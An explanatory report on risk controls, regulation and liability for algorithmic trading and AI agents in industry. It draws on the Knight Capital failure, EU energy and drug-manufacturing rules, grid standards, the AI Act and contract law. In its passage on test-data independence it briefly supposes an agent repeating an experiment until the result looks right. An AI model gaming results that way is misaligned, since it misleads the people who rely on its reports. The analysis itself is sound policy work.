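From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read such messages, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth. SMARS made 4 million trades from just 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information.

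Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, its orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

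| What went wrong | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| One server didn't receive the new code | A second technician checks every installation |
| Old code remained usable, and its flag had a new meaning | Delete unused code, or retest it after any change that affects it |
| Nobody acted on 97 error emails | Send errors to an alarm that someone must answer before trading starts |
| SMARS kept trading for orders it had already filled | Compare the orders leaving the router with those that entered it |
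| Position limits could not block orders | Connect a firm-wide limit to the software that sends orders |
| The router kept trading while engineers investigated | State in advance when to disconnect it and who may do so |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | Disconnect first, and test the reversal before relying on it |

Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its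 positions, and the same rate of loss on $100 million would have been about $7 million.

### The rules on automated trading

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires a broker to have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

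Knight's compliance department concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to quote real prices. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

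The European Union's standard for financial firms, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, is more specific. It supplements the MiFID II directive on financial markets. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. It must then introduce the algorithm with limits, such as on the number of orders and the size of positions. The firm must also check each order's price, value and volume before sending it, and cap how many messages it sends to an exchange.

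Another of its controls, aimed at loops like Knight's, requires the system to switch an algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its untraded orders. Staff monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Once a year, the firm must assess its own systems and controls and write a report on them.

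Firms can apply these controls only to algorithms they know they have. In a review, Britain's financial regulator therefore said it expects firms to keep a full inventory of their trading algorithms, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. Knight might have found Power Peg if it had kept an inventory that included code no longer in use.

### Energy traders get similar duties

MiFID covers financial products such as energy derivatives, while wholesale trading of electricity and gas for delivery comes under REMIT, another EU law, which was revised in 2024. *Are you ready for REMIT II*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, cites an erroneous order in Finland in November 2023 as an example of the risk. Such cases had until then appeared to involve human traders, but a key reason for the new rules was that an algorithm could make the same mistake.

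Those rules are in Article 5a, which is explained in the *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. A company that trades by algorithm must have effective risk controls and trading limits that prevent erroneous orders. It must also fully test and monitor its systems and have arrangements for when they fail. It must notify both ACER and its national regulator that it uses algorithms, and keep records for five years.

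REMIT defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition does not depend on the type of software, so an agent built on a language model that set the price of a battery's electricity on a European exchange would fall under it, whether the company built the agent or bought it.

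ACER reports that only 671 of the 21,169 registered market participants (3%) have told regulators that they use algorithms, although automated systems carried out 70% of the volume traded on the large exchange EPEX in 2024. Many registered companies rarely trade, which partly explains the gap. Only 2,812 were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026, and 671 is 24% of that number. A few large algorithmic traders could also account for much of the volume. From 29 October 2027, companies will have to report which algorithm placed each order, which will give regulators a better measure of algorithmic trading.

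Internal controls are of little use when a company intends the harm. In 2024, Spain's regulator penalised three companies whose bots had sent large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine, to the electricity exchange OMIE. According to the regulator, the companies wanted to overload the software that queued orders, so that their real offers came first when new transmission capacity to France became available. The companies could appeal. When the bots sent these orders, the queue was first come, first served. Since March 2023 it has ranked orders by price, which removes the reward for overloading it. Microsoft's simulated marketplace, like the old queue, rewarded whichever offer arrived first.

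### What the Dutch regulator found

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) surveyed energy traders in 2024. All respondents said they had preset limits and internal procedures for developing, testing and overseeing algorithms, according to ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. ACM did not check whether these procedures worked or traders followed them.

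The following year ACM examined companies' documents. Its *energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*, published in December 2025, reports that every company approached said it used checks before each trade. But the companies had only limited procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms. Some checked for irregular trading automatically, while others did so by hand and only occasionally. The findings suggest that a regulator learns more from documents than from a survey. They don't prove that anyone gave ACM a false answer in the 2024 survey, because the two groups of companies may not have been the same.

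Most companies had someone independent approve or oversee their algorithms, and ACM wants the rest to divide these duties clearly. For example, a trader should not be able to raise a limit alone. The Toronto laboratory's software lacked this protection when a new injection limit went straight into the campaign record.

Regulators also have to automate their own work. ACER collects more than 80 million transaction records a day, and in the year to March 2026 it notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. At a workshop in June, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including the use of AI, according to ACER's *Main takeaways* (2026). The voters had chosen to attend, so the result is only a rough guide to industry opinion. In August, ACER (2026) said its latest quarterly report explained how it was adapting its surveillance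 to algorithmic trading. ACER had 453 possible breaches of REMIT under review at the end of June, a total that includes manual trading.

### How drug makers validate a system

Trading rules are written on the assumption that some bad orders will reach the last check. Drug makers can't rely on a last check as much, because many tests destroy the product and a factory can test only a sample of each batch. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the body of rules for making medicines, therefore requires them to validate their processes by producing documented evidence that each process reliably does what it should.

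The EU's draft guidance on AI, Annex 22, shows how validation would apply to a trained model, such as one a factory might use to examine photographs of filled vials and reject the damaged ones. The EU and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published the draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

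PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* first requires a process expert to describe the model's intended use. The description covers the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and divides them into subgroups, such as cracks, loose seals and particles in the liquid. A process expert then sets the acceptance criteria, which the factory must approve before testing. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory needs to know how well its human inspectors perform.

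Suppose the inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, and the model catches 95 out of 100. By the Wilson formula used earlier for QuEra's laser, the model's true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish that it is as good as the inspectors. If it catches 190 out of 200, the range is 91% to 97%, which is enough because all of it is above 90%. The draft requires adequate statistical confidence for every subgroup, so the factory may need a couple of hundred vials with each kind of damage.

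The test data must be independent, meaning nobody used them to develop the model. The draft recommends keeping the developers away from the data or collecting the data only after training is complete. An audit trail must cover access to the data, giving a protected record of who viewed or changed them and when. The factory must also record how many times it has used the data. Otherwise a team could test versions of the model until one passed by luck, much as an agent could repeat an experiment until the result looked right.

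After approval, the model, the software around it and the whole process come under change control. If the factory installs a brighter lamp above the conveyor, someone has to assess whether the model needs retesting and justify any decision not to retest it. The factory must also monitor the model's performance and check that new images still resemble the test images. The draft suggests that the model return "undecided" when it has low confidence in an answer.

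Under the draft, a factory that relies on an operator to check the model's output can test the model less, but it must train the operator and monitor their performance, as for any manual task. This addresses a weakness of human approval by treating the reviewer's accuracy as something to measure.

### Generative models and models that keep learning

The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, models that keep learning, and models whose output can vary, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft also explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from these applications. A factory could use them for other work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

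A developer can remove most of the randomness from a language model's output and keep using one version of the model. That would weaken the draft's reason for excluding language models, but the draft would still exclude them by name. Repeatable output also offers only limited protection, because a fixed model can repeat the same wrong answer or change its answer when someone rewords the question.

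Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models fit these requirements badly even without a ban. A drug maker usually doesn't know what data a supplier used to train its model, so it can't show that the test data were new to the model. This objection is weaker for private data, since the factory could test the model on photographs of fresh vials taken after training had finished. Drapeau's other objections are harder to answer. The draft calls for identifying the features of an image that led to a decision, and a language model can only compose an explanation afterwards. Its probabilities also describe which words are likely to come next, so they are a poor guide to when it should return "undecided".

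The exclusion may not last. Many commenters on the draft wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider whether controls could make generative AI acceptable. One question for experts, listed on EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, was whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for generative AI whatever combination of controls and human oversight a company used.

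Annex 22 is expected to be published in early 2027, according to the minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026). Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still called it a draft in November. Until it is published, AI in European drug factories comes under Annex 11, the general rules for computer systems. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that these rules were last substantially updated in 2011 and were not written with machine learning in mind.

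### An American drug maker that relied on agents

The US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before selling its products. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the agent never mentioned it (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

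The factory had more basic problems, including insects and a failure to test finished products for microbes, so the case is poor evidence of how agents perform in a well-run company. It still shows how an omission can go unnoticed when nobody involved knows the rules. A reviewer can check the procedures an agent has written, but to notice that one is missing, the reviewer must know independently which ones are required.

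The company had stopped production. The FDA told it that if it resumed, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any output from an agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks how thorough this review must be, and whether a company could do less of it for a tool it has shown to be reliable. The FDA's letter does not settle either question. If reviewers miss as much as the people in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands did, the quality unit's approval will be weak evidence that an agent's output is correct.

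### Which controls suit agents

Limits checked just before an action are the easiest of these controls to apply to AI agents, and spending limits have already worked well in the Beer Game. A limit has to count open commitments. Knight's position limits left out orders that had been sent but not yet filled, which is the same mistake as ignoring goods in transit.

Comparing what leaves a system with what entered it would also work for agents. If a caterer asks for 40 chairs, a program can add up the chairs ordered from every seller and refuse the forty-first. In a laboratory, the European rule on repeated executions could become a limit of two attempts per well, after which a technician has to re-enable the agent. That limit would have stopped Genentech's agent from stirring up more and more foam, even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

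A kill function is less useful outside trading. In trading, it cancels orders that have not traded, and the firm can usually sell unwanted shares afterwards, even if at a loss. Suppose a purchasing agent sends 20 wrong orders an hour and someone notices after three hours. If suppliers take two days to accept an order, the company can withdraw all 60. If they accept automatically after six minutes, it can withdraw only the last two. In a laboratory, stopping the agent protects only the samples it has not yet processed. Limits applied before an action need to be tighter where less can be recovered afterwards.

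The record-keeping used in these industries also suits AI agents, with one addition. A trading firm can identify a fixed algorithm with a single code, but a company that uses an agent should record the agent's instructions, tools and model version with each action. If the company has to explain a decision five years later, it may be unable to run the agent again because the supplier has withdrawn the model.

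Validation is the hardest control to transfer, because it holds only if the system in use is the one that passed the test. Model updates and added instructions would require frequent retesting, as in an industrial plant. Most research laboratories aren't subject to GMP and can accept more change than a factory, but they still need to know which version of an agent produced a result.

Drug makers could avoid much of this difficulty by having an agent write a fixed program, as QuEra does, and validating that program as ordinary software. This suits repetitive work such as calculating a concentration, but not tasks in which the agent has to respond to something new.

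For those tasks, a company can focus its validation on the limits around the agent. EMA asked its experts how such controls can remain effective when the model behind them changes. A check that uses a language model to judge whether a request is safe needs a new test whenever that model changes, but a fixed limit itself does not. After an update, the agent may also make new kinds of mistakes that a fixed limit doesn't cover.

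## What do laws and official guidance require, and who is liable?

REMIT applies to energy traders and the draft Annex 22 to drug factories, so neither covers an agent that runs a research microscope or restocks a shop. For most operations, companies have to work from a mix of binding law and official advice. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law but not for ignoring advice. However, a judge may compare a company's conduct with the advice when deciding whether the company was careless.

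### Advice on AI in industrial equipment

The main official advice on AI in operational technology is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December. The advice is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in a plant, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

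Under the second principle, a plant should first check whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets before buying anything, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. Targets like these would give a plant an agreed reason to remove an agent that didn't meet them.

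The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions, as quoted in the first section, partly because the models tend to invent plausible but false information. They are less strict about ordinary control. They advise operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which doesn't rule out an agent that adjusts setpoints. They hold humans responsible for functional safety, but that principle doesn't determine which company pays after an accident.

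Operators should be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners also recommend deciding in advance how badly the AI must perform before this happens. In the reactor, for example, a fixed program could take over whenever the agent's purity predictions were off by more than one percentage point for three batches in a row.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. That suits a system that predicts failures. An agent that writes setpoints needs inbound access, so a plant that follows this advice would have to route the agent's changes through a person or a tightly controlled gateway. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes October 2026 tests showing that AI models can reach and operate industrial equipment.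 Agencies insist on separation because of this kind of danger.

A buyer can make official advice binding by writing it into a contract. The agencies suggest that vendors disclose the AI features in their products and where the models run, and tell customers if they find the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also restrict what the vendor does with the plant's data and let the operator switch AI features off. A buyer of an agent should also require advance notice of any change to the underlying model, since the plant may need to repeat its tests.

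CISA (2026) and partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that it addresses both developers and organisations that use agents. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

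### What the grid's mandatory standards leave out

NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, writes mandatory standards for large power stations, transmission lines and their control centres. Its cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They contain nothing for or against AI, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI was common, as Tom Alrich explains in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*

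The CIP standards apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that could open a circuit breaker would meet that test, but in Alrich's view, one that only advised an authorised operator to open it would not. On this reading, most of today's grid agents are outside the standards because they only give advice.

Alrich sees no problem with that unless operators follow the advice blindly. The radiologists in the earlier experiment did not follow advice blindly, yet wrong suggestions misled many of them. An operator who has passed every check the standards require can therefore still act on a bad recommendation and affect the grid.

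NERC's CIP-004 standard requires background checks and training for people with electronic access to important systems. NERC has no equivalent for AI agents. Some security specialists want to change the standards so that agents can have access. Alrich opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or prove that a fault has been fixed, and that the grid needs 100% certainty.

No relay or human operator provides 100% certainty either, and the N-1 rule exists because components fail. Alrich makes a stronger point when he asks how a utility could assess the risk beforehand. Engineers can use a relay's service history to estimate how often it will fail, but they have no comparable record for an agent that decides when to disconnect a line.

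Another gap concerns model updates. CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for each system, such as its software versions, and to control changes to that baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering the baseline. For instance, if a control-room tool uses a model on the vendor's servers, its answers can change while the program on the utility's computer stays the same.

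NERC requires certified operators to staff the control-room positions that manage the grid in real time, so a utility can't simply replace them with an agent. The requirement doesn't restrict which software those operators may consult. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advice and doesn't add to the mandatory standards.

In comments published by the American Public Power Association about NERC's January 2026 plan for the CIP standards, NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim said that grid operations were changing faster than the standards. A growing share of equipment, including smaller systems and those run by third parties, is outside the stricter rules. In a survey for the plan, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th among the risks, two places above "regulatory lag", according to slides from Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas. That ranking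 covers attacks, so it doesn't measure concern about an agent's own mistakes.

Voluntary work may fill some of these gaps sooner. In August, EPRI (2026) launched SAFERai.power, which will produce a list of risks and failure modes, templates for evidence from vendors and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO among the founding members, but their membership doesn't make the results mandatory. AAIGF-E, a research framework proposed in the journal *Smart Cities*, has no official force either.

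### When the EU counts an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

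The Act's high-risk category covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent used by a power company is therefore not automatically high-risk.

An agent that disconnects equipment to prevent a fire clearly has a safety purpose, while one that chooses the wording of customers' bills clearly doesn't, and its failure wouldn't hurt anyone. An agent that schedules 200,000 household batteries to save money is harder to classify. Its purpose is economic, but the earlier example showed that a bad schedule could seriously disturb the grid.

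The preamble to the amendment supports excluding such an agent. Under it, the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) determines the system's intended purpose, and a system intended solely for purposes such as automation, efficiency or optimising performance does not count as having a "safety function". But the binding definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a preamble can't override it. A provider that relied on marketing its agent as "optimisation" would therefore be taking a legal risk.

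On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and it took comments until 23 June, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts*. Guidelines can explain how the Commission interprets the definition of "high-risk", but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

The provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document the design, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure, can keep logs and can be overseen by people. For critical infrastructure, the provider, not an outside assessor, checks compliance. The company that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

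A user can also become a provider. If a water company assigns a general-purpose agent to prevent dangerous pressure, the agent becomes high-risk and the company takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share information with the company, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Act also requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its components. The amendment added fines for breaking either rule.

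Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For agents, the likely dispute is whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. It usually should, because the old test results may no longer apply.

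### Robots and other machinery

An agent may control a robotic arm that can injure someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets binding safety requirements for such equipment and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires, among other things, that machinery that changes its own behaviour or works with some autonomy stay within its defined task and movement space.

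The July amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act under which both the Act and the Machinery Regulation would have applied in full. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. There are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply. A manufacturer in 2027 will therefore have to show that an AI-controlled arm is safe without a dedicated standard to follow, although it may use suitable standards written for the AI Act.

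Connecting an agent to a machine can also shift the manufacturer's duties to the company that connects it. This happens if the company modifies the machine, physically or through software, in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and the change creates a hazard that needs new protective equipment. An integrator that let an agent move a robot arm outside its guarded area could take on these duties.

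### Montana's law

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. Most of the act instead limits the state's power to restrict computing.

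This is a light duty. The law requires the policy only after deployment, so an agent could already be controlling a pumping station while its owner was still working out the risks. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the controls. The joint guidance recommends testing away from live equipment first, but it is voluntary.

### Agents that fall between the rules

The table applies these rules to two agents that could do expensive damage.

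| Rule | Agent that orders a plant's supplies | Agent that runs a research instrument |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | Outside, unless it could affect the grid within 15 minutes | Outside, unless connected to grid systems |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Usually outside, because purchasing is not a safety function | Usually outside; the whole Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research |
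| Machinery Regulation | Outside, because it is not part of a machine | May cover a robotic arm, but not machinery specially designed for temporary research use in a laboratory |
| Montana's law | Outside, unless it helps to control a critical facility | Outside, for the same reason |

The ordering agent can still cause physical harm. It could buy the wrong grade of a chemical, which the reactor would then process, and machinery rules that protect the operator from moving parts would not prevent this. A company could reasonably apply the joint guidance to such an agent anyway, particularly the advice on fallback and vendor contracts.

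Some existing laws still apply to these agents. Employers must protect laboratory staff from moving robotic arms, and rules on chemicals cover whatever the agent buys. The AI Act also requires companies that use AI to support their staff's understanding of it, although since the amendment it no longer requires staff to reach any particular level. Liability for most losses caused by an ordering agent, though, will depend on contracts and general liability law.

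### Does an agent's agreement bind its owner?

Suppose the reactor makes an ingredient for hand cream, and the plant tells its agent to buy high-purity solvent. The agent orders a cheaper industrial grade instead. The supplier delivers what the agent ordered, an analyser at the loading bay passes it, and impurities ruin a batch worth €200,000.

If a plant's AI agent orders solvent, the plant will probably have to pay for it. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can be held liable for a contract, so courts generally attribute its actions to whoever uses it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, takes a similar approach, but it is binding only in countries that enact it.

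In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline had to compensate him. The case concerned a misleading statement and a small sum, so it has limited value as a precedent for commercial contracts.

A closer precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency trading platform, its software forced two customers' accounts to buy from another trader's program at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. The judges looked at what the trader's programmer knew and intended to decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake. That test works for a fixed script, but the programmer of an agent that generates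 its own offers may never have thought about the price, so courts may need to ask what the company knew when it deployed the agent.

A supplier usually can't enforce an order that it knows is a mistake. If the agent had ordered 4,000 tonnes of solvent for a plant that normally buys four, the plant would have a good argument against enforcement. But industrial-grade solvent is an ordinary product, so the supplier would have had no reason to suspect a mistake in this order. A private instruction to the agent won't help the plant much, because the supplier couldn't see it. A signed mandate specifying high purity would give the plant a stronger case if the supplier could read it.

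### Who pays for the ruined batch?

The plant, as operator, bears the €200,000 loss unless it can shift it to someone else. Its claims depend on why the mistake happened.

| Company | Facts that would point to it | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It let the agent buy materials without a purity check | None; the loss already falls here |
| Integrator | Its purchasing tool dropped the purity requirement before the agent saw it | The contract may cap its liability |
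| Equipment maker | The analyser was faulty and passed impure solvent | The warranty may cover only repairs, or the plant may have skipped a calibration |
| Model developer | The model received the requirement and ignored it | Its terms may exclude such losses, and one error doesn't prove that the model was defective |

A claim for breach of contract is usually the simplest. If the integrator promised that the agent would buy only approved grades, the plant may need to prove only that the integrator broke that promise. But if the contract caps the integrator's liability at a year's fees of €50,000, the plant recovers at most a quarter of its loss, however clear the integrator's fault. The plant may have no contract with the model developer if the integrator bought access to the model.

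To win in negligence, the plant must show that another company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. One test of reasonable care, from a 1947 American case, asks whether

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an automatic comparison of each order with a list of approved grades would cost €2,000 a year, and without it there is a 5% chance each year of losing a €200,000 batch. The expected loss is €10,000, so leaving out the check looks careless. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and here nobody may have known the 5% in advance. Published advice can help to show which precautions a careful company would have considered.

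The same test can count against the plant, which could have installed the check itself. If a court found the plant 40% responsible, the plant's claim would fall to €120,000 before any cap. In many common-law countries, courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as lost profits on later orders that the customer cancelled.

The available evidence may determine the outcome before any of these rules apply. Without logs of what the agent received, the plant can't tell whether the integrator's tool dropped the purity requirement or the model ignored it. A plant should therefore secure access to these logs, including the model version, in its contracts before an incident.

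The plant can't claim compensation for the batch under the EU's revised product liability directive (2024/2853), because the directive doesn't allow claims by companies and excludes property used only for professional purposes. It lets people claim for injury or property damage without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

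The result would be different if the contaminated ingredient reached a customer and burned their skin. The customer could claim against the maker of the hand cream, and against the plant if its defective ingredient caused the injury. They might also argue that the agent was a defective product, because the directive explicitly covers software and AI. A software maker can remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product through updates. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume either one if the claimant shows it is likely.

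Claims outside these rules still depend on contract or national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Should the model developer be liable?

The case for making developers pay is strongest when a fault comes from the model itself. A developer can test the model in ways its customers can't, and one correction can protect thousands of plants. The developer can also spread the cost of accidents across all its customers through its prices. If its contracts exclude liability for every loss, it has less financial reason to find rare faults, and a small plant with no bargaining power pays for faults it couldn't have detected or fixed.

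However, the developer doesn't know that a particular order will go into a reactor, or what a ruined batch would cost. The operator chooses the agent's permissions, and a €2,000 check at the plant may prevent the loss more cheaply than any change to the model. If the developer paid for every error, operators would have less reason to install such checks. Developers might also refuse to supply laboratories and factories, or charge low-risk users for accidents caused by high-risk ones. It is also difficult to prove that a model is defective, since even a good one will sometimes make mistakes.

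These objections are good reasons not to make the developer pay for every loss, but they don't justify exempting it completely. The operator should generally bear losses that a reasonable limit on the agent would have prevented. The developer is more responsible than the operator if it hid a known fault, said the model was suitable for work it couldn't do, or changed the model without warning. If both contributed, a court or contract can divide the loss.

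Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 differ on developer liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developer. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses AI to serve a client, provided the developer publishes information about the model's design and limitations. That protection assumes that a qualified person can judge the output, but no such person reviewed the solvent order before the agent sent it.
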